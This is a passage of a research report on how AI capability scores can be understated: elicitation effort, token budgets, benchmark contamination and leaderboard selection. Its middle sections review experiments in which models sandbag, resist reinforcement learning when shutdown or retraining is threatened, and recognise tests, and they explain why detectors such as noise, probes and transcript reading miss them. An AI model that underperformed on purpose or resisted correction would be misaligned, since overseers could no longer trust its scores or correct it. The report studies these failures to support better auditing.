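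The effect of the budget for a single attempt is even better documented. Testers usually count this budget in tokens, the chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million allowed models to solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

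*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on two simulated attacks, using up to 100 million tokens. Results improved by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and showed no sign of leveling off. The operator needed no technical skill to get this improvement and just had to let the model keep working.

Large budgets help much less on some other tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance on programming tasks by about 25%, but on a test of health questions every model leveled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending helped agents break into systems but brought no meaningful gain when they investigated security logs. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI thinks extra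 computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

Where a larger token budget raises scores, it can also change estimates of pace. AISI's version of the time horizon for hacking is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated with the smaller budget that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings, so a tester who switched from the larger budget to the smaller one would hide about 13 months of progress at that rate.

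Testing every model with the same small budget can still mislead, because newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones do. AISI found that the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a company reported only small-budget results, an outsider who knew the steeper trend would think the company had cut its pace by more than a third, even if it hadn't slowed at all.

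### Extra training and refusals

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompting methods and agent software. It compared them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to raise the score by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

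Davidson and colleagues used other people's results rather than running their own experiments. Different techniques helped with different tasks, so multiplying the factors together doesn't show how much better a model could be. The newer experiments change one thing at a time on current models. They support the claim that gains can be very large, but METR's result with Claude Code shows that a tester can put in more effort without raising the score.

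Davidson and colleagues also found that fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That is a small sum for the developer but could be a large one for an outside tester, since 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million. There is less evidence on how much light fine-tuning improves a current frontier model. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy asked, as an open question, whether fine-tuning can reliably correct under-elicitation.

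Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test of dangerous abilities usually counts a refusal as a failure. If a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refused half of those, it would score 30%. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large AI companies, recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions of models for testing, possibly with extra training in the abilities of concern. Otherwise the test measures how well the safety training works, and someone with the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) may be able to undo that training cheaply.

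### Why a low score is hard to challenge

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9% and not the 62.7%, though both figures are accurate. If low scores counted as evidence of restraint, OpenAI could quote the 62.7% instead and truthfully say that it came from the official standard setup. Nobody could accuse it of rigging the test, even though it would know that its model could do much better.

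A developer that wanted to look slow could defend almost any cut in testing effort by citing reputable testers who had good reasons for similar cuts, and could give the same reasons. AISI deliberately limits its trend measurements to 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent program, and says that this understates what models can do. Starace turned reasoning off for all five models, partly because its cost was unpredictable. Starace also notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting the software for two models in its main time horizon study and gave the others less attention.

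AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800. A company that trains frontier models can hardly cite cost as its reason for using a small token budget, at least on tests like these. A shortage of skilled labor is a better excuse, because adapting software to a new model takes time and an outsider can't easily say how many weeks would have been enough.

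The developer also knows things about its model that testers need. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected capabilities and about elicitation. This is sensible when both sides want to find out what the model can do. It would be much less reassuring if OpenAI had promised its rivals to limit the model's capabilities, because OpenAI would then have a reason to keep the score low.

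An outsider who sees a low score usually can't tell whether the developer was saving effort on the test or hiding what the model can do. The outsider may not need to know which in order to judge whether the developer has slowed down, since either one makes a flat score weaker evidence. Proof of deceit would matter for assigning blame, but in both cases the next step would be to ask for a better test.

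### Standards, budgets and margins

Agreeing in advance on how to run a test can make it better. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers record the prompts and settings they tried, including those they rejected. It also recommends that they adjust these on one set of questions and take the final score from another, so that they don't tailor the setup to the questions that are scored. NAAIMES wants everyone to grade in the same way but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance. The guidance does not cover agents, although software and budgets have some of their largest effects on agents' scores.

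A stricter standard would require the same setup for every test. That would make scores comparable and prevent a company from quietly trying less hard this year than last. But a fixed setup misses gains that come from better setups, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. It can also favor some companies over others. In Starace's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell far more than GPT-5.5's when it had to use the wrong program. What counts as reasonable effort will also change. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats some of its advice as evolving norms. Companies would need to update the standard regularly and rerun old models under each new version.

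AISI has more recently proposed reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model reach harder tasks. This approach would reveal that a tester stopped too early, but not that they used poor software, because scores can level off in one setup and rise much higher in another. Published spending can also mislead readers who take it as a sign of effort. For example, GPT-6 Astra's standard runs cost more than its adapted runs but scored lower.

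Another remedy is to add a safety margin by assuming that the model is somewhat more capable than its score indicates. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. This suits a danger threshold, where testers can accept some false alarms for the sake of caution.

Margins work less well for judging pace. If under-elicitation lowered every score by the same amount, subtracting an old score from a new one would cancel the error, and no margin would be needed. But AISI found that small budgets understate the ability of newer models by more, and Starace found no general tendency for the gap to shrink as models improve, so the margin would have to allow for a changing error. A sevenfold margin on AISI's time horizon, enough to cover the difference between its two budgets, would equal over a year of progress at the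 rate AISI measured. With a margin that wide, a developer's pace could halve without being detected for a long time.

Testers could also fine-tune the models themselves, and so depend less on the developer's effort. They would need money, good training examples, and either the weights or a service that lets them train the model without seeing the weights. Open Philanthropy warned that outside testers already had trouble getting access and that tighter security would make access harder to get. If the tester's training raised the score, the developer might object that the tester had taught the model something new. If the developer's promise was about what its AI can do, this objection is weak when the extra training is cheap, because the developer could do the same training in private.

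Publishing a standard result beside one from a setup adapted to the developer's models, as ARC Prize now does, seems better than publishing either alone. Rivals can use the standard result to compare models, and the adapted one shows how much the standard result may understate a model's capability. But the adapted setup relies on features that the developer provides, so it may not produce the highest score the model could get. Outsiders can sometimes find a better setup. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents ran that test itself, and public games can be easier than the official ones (GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% officially), so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

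But about five weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had published the settings that raised its models' scores. It thought the models were better than they looked, and it wanted customers and testers to know. Under a pacing agreement that rewarded low scores, it would have had a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected. Testers would then have to find the best settings without help from the people most likely to know them.

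## Experiments on deliberate underperformance

If a developer tests a model halfheartedly, a better tester can still find out what the model can do. Sandbagging, in which the model itself performs worse than it could, is harder to correct. Sometimes the developer trains or instructs the model to score low, which falsely suggests that development has slowed. A model may also underperform without anyone intending it, for example because it has information that a high score would lead to retraining. The developer is then misled too, and could sincerely tell rivals that progress had slowed when it hadn't.

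Developers can also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it.

### The first experiments

Researchers mostly study sandbagging by building a model that underperforms and then checking whether anyone can detect or undo it. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that such models are easy to make. In one of its experiments, described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a model was told to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. It did, though it readily answered correctly under neutral instructions. Fine-tuning could also produce the effect, and the models kept their general performance. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is therefore not reassuring in itself, even when the model scores well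 on other tests. But the prompting experiment required an explicit instruction, which anyone who can read the model's full input would see.

Hidden abilities are easier to study when researchers can prove they exist. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore used password-locked models, which do a task well only when the input contains a secret password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. Experimenters can measure the full ability with the password, then try to recover it without the password. They locked models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on programming, mathematics, critiques of faulty code and multiple-choice exams.

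Very little training undid the lock. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exams took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. The experimenters could also use reinforcement learning, grading the model's attempts instead of providing demonstrations. This recovered most of the ability in programming and criticism but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

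These results are encouraging for a tester who can train the model and has good answers to train it on. But demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, and good answers are scarcest for the most advanced tasks, which a rival most wants to check. Greenblatt and colleagues also didn't try to imitate a developer that works hard to hide abilities from auditors. Such a developer might try to make further training fail.

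Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, found in 2024 that models could underperform without an instruction to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one test in which a model was given the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research, then learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and stated in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Apollo's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even without a goal in its prompt. Apollo had still placed the incentive where the model would come across it, so the tests are better evidence that models can deliberately underperform than of how often they would.

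### Auditors who didn't know which models were sandbagging

A hidden ability is much easier to recover if the tester already knows that it exists. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested auditors who did not know which models were hiding abilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked sandbaggers, one underperforming on most tests and the other only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but two of them had harmless quirks that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

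In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It was right about only one of the five models. It caught the sandbagger that failed at hacking, but it wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and judged the other sandbagger to be the only model fit to deploy.

One of the falsely accused models was a copy of a small public model, padded to make it look bigger. The auditors expected more of it and became suspicious when it performed like a small model. Under a pacing agreement, rivals who expect a company to advance quickly may similarly mistake a weak model for one that is underperforming on purpose.

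In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, catching the broad sandbagger and clearing one honest model, but it now mistook the hacking sandbagger for an honest model. It had run out of time to train that model on a hacking task. When Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, training on one demonstration raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have persuaded the blue team. Real auditors also have deadlines, so they could miss a sandbagger that training would expose.

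The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to deceive. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest models. Ten models and one group of auditors are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected. But the contrast between the games suggests that auditors' success in easy cases is little evidence that they would catch a developer that is trying hard to deceive them.

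### How the detection methods compare

**Further training** was the most effective method in the auditing game. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on that test. Training also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by about 10 points on science questions, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The size of the rise also did not show how much a model had been hiding, since the hacking sandbagger gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

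Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models to remove possible sandbagging, which they consider more practical than detecting it. But testers would need good examples for every ability they want to check. Training the broad sandbagger on one test improved it on most others, while the hacking sandbagger improved at hacking only when its training included hacking. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered none of the lost performance.

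Testers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning instead, but a model can resist it. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful behavior, so it can't improve a model that never succeeds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this resistance in versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. One version normally passed about 65% of the checks on a programming test, but only about 20% when the input showed signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning barely changed the low score. A biology model got worse under apparent test conditions while improving under other conditions.

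Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples restored the programming model's performance within about 100 training steps. Jang and colleagues also found that training is harder to resist on tests with partial credit than on multiple-choice tests, because it can reinforce partly successful attempts. They used one family of fairly small models and one training algorithm, so a different training procedure might have recovered more performance.

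With **added noise**, the tester makes small random changes to a model's weights and repeats the test, which requires no correct examples. Noise should make a model worse if it isn't sandbagging, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the ability. Tice and colleagues divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. The average gain was never above about 14% for models that weren't sandbagging and never below about 18% for those that were, and one sandbagging model's score rose tenfold. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models that were not used to train it.

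They also found that Mistral Large underperformed, without being instructed to, after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved 66.6% of 30 math problems, while two noisy versions of it solved all 30.

In most of these experiments, however, the researchers had told the model to do badly. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on their two sandbaggers after the game and found a much weaker signal. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well, and the results varied too much to tell the two apart reliably.

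**Reading internal activations** means examining the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The blue team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognize the patterns that appear when a model is dishonest. The probes gave high readings for the broad sandbagger across many tests. These readings were the best evidence against that model in the first phase, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes failed on the hacking sandbagger, and they also reacted to one honest model's habit of using double negatives.

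**Reading answers and reasoning** produced the most contradictory results. Jang and colleagues had a small commercial model rate how suspicious each answer looked, and it reliably told their sandbaggers from models that were really weaker, even when it couldn't see their private reasoning. In the auditing game, automated tools and human readers found nothing suspicious in the broad sandbagger, whose mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Taylor's red team had expected auditors to read the transcripts and prepared for it, which probably explains much of the difference.

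Testers can also look for scores lower than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and it has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores 10 must be able to identify many of the correct answers to avoid them. Psychologists have long used this principle to detect people who feign memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. This method would also fail to detect a company that wanted to look slow, because its best target would be last year's score, which is well above chance.

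A newer method trains a model to report what it has learned to do. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tried this on the two sandbagging models from the auditing game. These models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other problems. One such response would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a model was sandbagging from 50% to 68%, or from 10% to only 19%. The reports also didn't identify what the models were actually doing.

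| Method | Success | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct examples | Restored both sandbaggers in the auditing game | Some honest models gained about 10 points | Weights or a training service, and good examples |
| Added noise | 96% accuracy for Tice and colleagues, weak signal in the auditing game | Scores also rose for models that were performing well | Permission to alter the weights and run many tests |
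| Reading activations | Pointed to one of two sandbaggers | Reacted to harmless habits of speech | The model's internal activity |
| Reading answers and reasoning | Reliable for Jang and colleagues, missed the broad sandbagger in the auditing game | Contributed to accusations against all three honest models | Transcripts, preferably with private reasoning |
| Trained self-reports | Sandbagging in 33.0% of responses | Sandbagging in 15.8% of responses | Weights or a training service |

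A rival that sees only published scores can't use any of these methods. Transcripts would be easiest for a company to share, but reading them failed against a determined red team. The method that worked best requires the tester to change the model.

### Whether models underperform on their own

Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that nobody had trained to sandbag. They told each model that it was in training and that showing high ability would lead to its shutdown or retraining. When they also suggested how to underperform, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or held back for safety reasons.

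In another version, the prompt was neutral and 12 models could find the information in files. A judge model classed 23.3% of the runs as deliberate resistance to training when the files gave full details, and 17.9% (43 of 240) when they gave the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that models can reason about such resistance but rarely act on it, since many thought about the consequences and then did the task properly. But the 43 runs were classed as resistance even though the files in that condition did not suggest a strategy.

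The best evidence from real testing comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had another of its models screen 2,440 transcripts from tests of biology, hacking and AI research for signs of sandbagging or refusal. A researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. In six, the model considered refusing but decided to make a real effort, and in one it declined to exploit a loophole that would have improved its score. In the other two, both on a dangerous biology task, the model wrote that it should not try too hard at the most harmful part. This happened in a version that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Anthropic later reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

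Only nine of the 2,440 transcripts were doubtful, but Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and it relied on reading what the model wrote. It would be most likely to catch a model that had to reason about whether and how to underperform, and much less likely to catch one trained to fail habitually, like those in the auditing game. The result is therefore better evidence that these models weren't choosing to underperform than that no developer could have arranged for them to do so. The check may also become less useful for detecting chosen underperformance, since Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

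A model that underperforms only during tests has to recognize them, and models increasingly can. According to figures collected in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude models showed internal signs of recognizing a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* to measure how well models recognize tests and how recognizable each test is, which could help testers choose or redesign tests.

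Estimates of a model's awareness that it is being tested are still rough. Anthropic compared three ways of measuring it in Mythos 5: using probes, translating the model's internal activity into words, and asking the model afterwards whether the situation had been a test. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognized.

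There is good evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, but little that this currently lowers their capability scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed results, including one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on models' answers. When Anthropic suppressed signs of awareness inside Mythos 5, misbehavior increased modestly, which suggests that the model behaves somewhat better when it thinks it is being tested, but the experiment did not measure ability.

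### From experimental models to a company with a motive

Taylor and colleagues consider their setup representative of a malicious developer, because their red team trained the models directly to underperform. Their results should therefore apply more readily to a company faking restraint than to a model acting on its own. A model that chose to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, or adapt to the auditors' attempts to catch it.

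A company would have more people and computing power than the red team, and perhaps months to prepare. It might also know in advance which tests and detection methods to expect. It would not be bound by the rules of the game, which barred the red team from training its models against activation-based detectors. Earlier research had found that such training can work. Single demonstrations are also less certain to succeed against a company, since password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore.

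On the other hand, the red team only had to fool the auditors, while a company would also have to keep its product good. Changing one behavior without affecting others is difficult. Two of Taylor's honest models lost around ten percentage points on hacking challenges just from acquiring harmless quirks, and one of Jang's locked models became worse at mathematics. A large company could probably limit such damage, but it would have to do so again for each new model. The scheme would also leave behind training data and code, and some of the company's employees would know about it.

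A company could also look slow by putting less effort into its tests, which is far easier to excuse than training a model to fail. It would have the most reason to sandbag if outsiders tested its best model themselves, with plenty of effort. Detecting sandbagging therefore matters more as the rest of the testing improves.

### Hiding an ability while selling it

Whether a company could hide a dangerous ability and still sell it depends partly on how many customers use it. If thousands of businesses use a model for programming, a low programming score will look odd to them, and a rival can buy access and run its own tests. The model would have to do badly for testers and well for customers. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from testers. Jang's programming model showed that such selective underperformance is possible on a small scale.

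Independent tests on the road exposed Volkswagen, and AI testers could similarly make their tests look like ordinary work and buy access under a name the company doesn't recognize. Anthropic's experience suggests this would help but might not be enough. Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested when the scenarios were based on real programming sessions. Probe readings for these scenarios were about the same as for real use, but the other two measures were still markedly higher. Some dangerous requests would also look suspicious however realistic the setting.

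An ability that few customers use is easier to hide. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that made it less effective at developing frontier AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original policy, under which the model would keep answering with no notice to users that the restriction was active. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. After an outcry, it made the restriction visible within days. Its apps now send affected requests to an older model and notify the user.

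Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up less careful developers, not to fool testers, and it had disclosed the policy in its system card. But the case shows that a company can weaken a model on sale in one narrow area and expect the change to affect almost no customers. This area matters most for pacing, and an outsider who used the public model to measure Anthropic's progress in it would have underestimated that progress. Critics learned about the restriction from the system card, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone would have discovered it by using the model.

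A company can also sell an ability only to selected customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks the restrictions on hacking, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of trusted partners. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because it passes such requests to that model. Anthropic explained the difference openly and had a good safety reason. If it had published only Fable 5's hacking scores, they would have been accurate but would have shown almost no progress, even though its partners were already using the stronger version.

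## The record of published benchmarks: private test sets and selective reporting

Known distortions in published benchmark results mostly make models look better than they are, because companies have wanted high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and found that commercial and competitive pressures often put record scores ahead of other concerns. Testers have therefore guarded against inflated scores, for example by keeping their questions secret. A pacing agreement would rely on many of the same tests, but it would give companies a reason to want low scores.

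### Test questions in the training data

Contamination happens when test questions, or text very like them, get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of that data from the public web, where many benchmarks' questions and answers are available. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

One way to measure the effect is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, then the standard test of school mathematics, with a new set called GSM1k that copied its style and difficulty. Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. Memorization seems to be part of the cause,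 because models more likely to generate GSM8k questions word for word tended to show a bigger drop, although this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation between models.

*DCR* (2025) instead estimates how contaminated each model is and reduces its score by that proportion. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 59.5% on GSM8k with an estimated contamination of 36.1%, which gives an adjusted score of 59.5 × (1 − 0.361) = 38.0%. The score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B falls from 50.7% to 37.0%. The adjusted scores are estimates, since nobody retested the models on clean questions. If they are right, nearly all of the larger model's lead came from contamination, because the lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.0. A company that had released these as successive models would then have appeared to make steady progress when it had made hardly any.

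Contamination is still common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company abandoned a programming benchmark that it had helped to make the industry standard. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires a model to repair a real fault in one of 12 open-source software projects, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its questions didn't reveal too much.

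OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, but it found a second fault that lowers scores. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model often failed, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be so badly specified or tested that even the best model would find them extremely difficult or impossible. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The leading models were running out of tasks they could fairly be expected to solve, but anyone watching this benchmark alone might have thought the industry was slowing down.

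OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which gave the opposite impression. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the hidden tests reject correct repairs, while others accept incomplete ones. Faults like these can distort a trend in either direction. In both cases, OpenAI published its audit only after people had been using the scores for months.

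In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include checks for leaked questions, a list of hidden requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Epoch AI has started to publish such reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that of eight more benchmarks, one had passed, three were flawed, and too little had been disclosed about the other four for a verdict.

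### One published score from many private tries

A company can also raise its score without any leak by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the rating system used in chess:

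P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 50-point lead should therefore win about 57% of the votes against its rival.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data from 2 million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic groups, and suspect that only certain companies knew private testing was possible.

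Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions, both plausible candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

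The margin of error on these scores was around plus or minus 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. The highest of 27 scores drawn from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best result could expect to gain about 20 points from luck alone, and more if the copies differed. Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The live tests are better evidence, though they involved only four entries. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

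Private testing also gives a company more of the users' prompts, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from the Arena, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This has much the same effect as contamination, except that the company needs only the type of question, not the actual questions.

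### Who holds the questions

A private test set is meant to prevent contamination by keeping the questions from the public and from developers. How well this works depends on who can see the questions. In early 2025, there was a dispute over access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had just announced a record score on it for a new model, o3, and it emerged that OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark.

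Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

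*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a statement from Epoch AI that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he added that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished.

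None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to take the company's word that it had not, on a test they had thought was independent.

A holdout set lets a tester check for cheating by comparing two scores. A model that has learned the solutions it could see should do better on those problems than on the 50 held-out problems. But with only 50 held-out problems, a modest amount of cheating could go unnoticed. For a model that solves about a quarter of each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more about one time in twenty.

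Private tests also saturate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath in June, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier.

### Why secrecy doesn't prevent a low score

Locking up an exam paper stops students from learning the answers in advance, but it doesn't stop a student from leaving questions blank. A developer that wants a low score is in the same position. Suppose a tester has written an excellent set of questions and nobody else has ever seen them. The developer still has several options:

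1. **Submit a weaker model.** The tester asks for the company's best model, and the company provides an earlier checkpoint or a smaller version. The tester sees only the answers, which are honest answers from a real model. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company sold.
2. **Limit the computing budget.** If the tester insists on the best model, the company can recommend a low reasoning setting or a short time limit. As GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, such settings can lower a score drastically.
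3. **Train the model to fail.** If the tester also insists on a generous budget, the company can train the model to do badly at this kind of task. It needs to know the subject of the test but not the questions.
4. **Decline the test.** The company can call it too expensive, insecure or out of date. OpenAI had good reasons to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, and a company could give very similar reasons for dropping a benchmark on which its next model would do embarrassingly well.

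The developer can do any of these without seeing the test questions. A holdout set wouldn't expose the developer, because a weaker model does worse on both the public and the held-out problems, leaving no suspicious gap between the two scores.

A company could also select among private results to look weaker than it is. Publishing only the worst of 27 equally good entries would make it look about 20 points weaker. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to let each company test perhaps three variants at a time. Under those rules, a company couldn't withdraw a high score, but it could still avoid entering its strongest version. The rules therefore protect better against inflated scores than against understated ones.

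Secrecy can make a low score harder to challenge. If the questions are public, a rival can buy access to the model and repeat the test with better tools or a larger budget, and anyone can check for faulty tasks, as OpenAI did with both programming benchmarks. If the questions are private, outsiders need the cooperation of whoever holds them to do either. Epoch AI can test any model on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned, but it can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. If Anthropic doubted an OpenAI model's low score on those problems, it would need OpenAI's consent to run the test itself.

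Contamination from public questions can change from one model to the next. If a company removed test questions from its training data, its next model would lose the advantage of having seen them, and its score could stay flat even though the model was better. If the estimates for Qwen2.5-7B are right, a model of the same ability trained without the test questions would have scored more than 20 points lower. Testing the old and new models on the same fresh questions would correct for this, as long as the questions stayed private until both tests were over.

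Both kinds of test would be useful for judging restraint. Private questions protect against score increases that come from memorization, and public ones let rivals dispute a low score. Ganhotra's audit trail could also help with low scores if it recorded which checkpoint the company submitted, what budget that checkpoint had and which other versions the company tried.

### Whether many tests make a low score harder to fake

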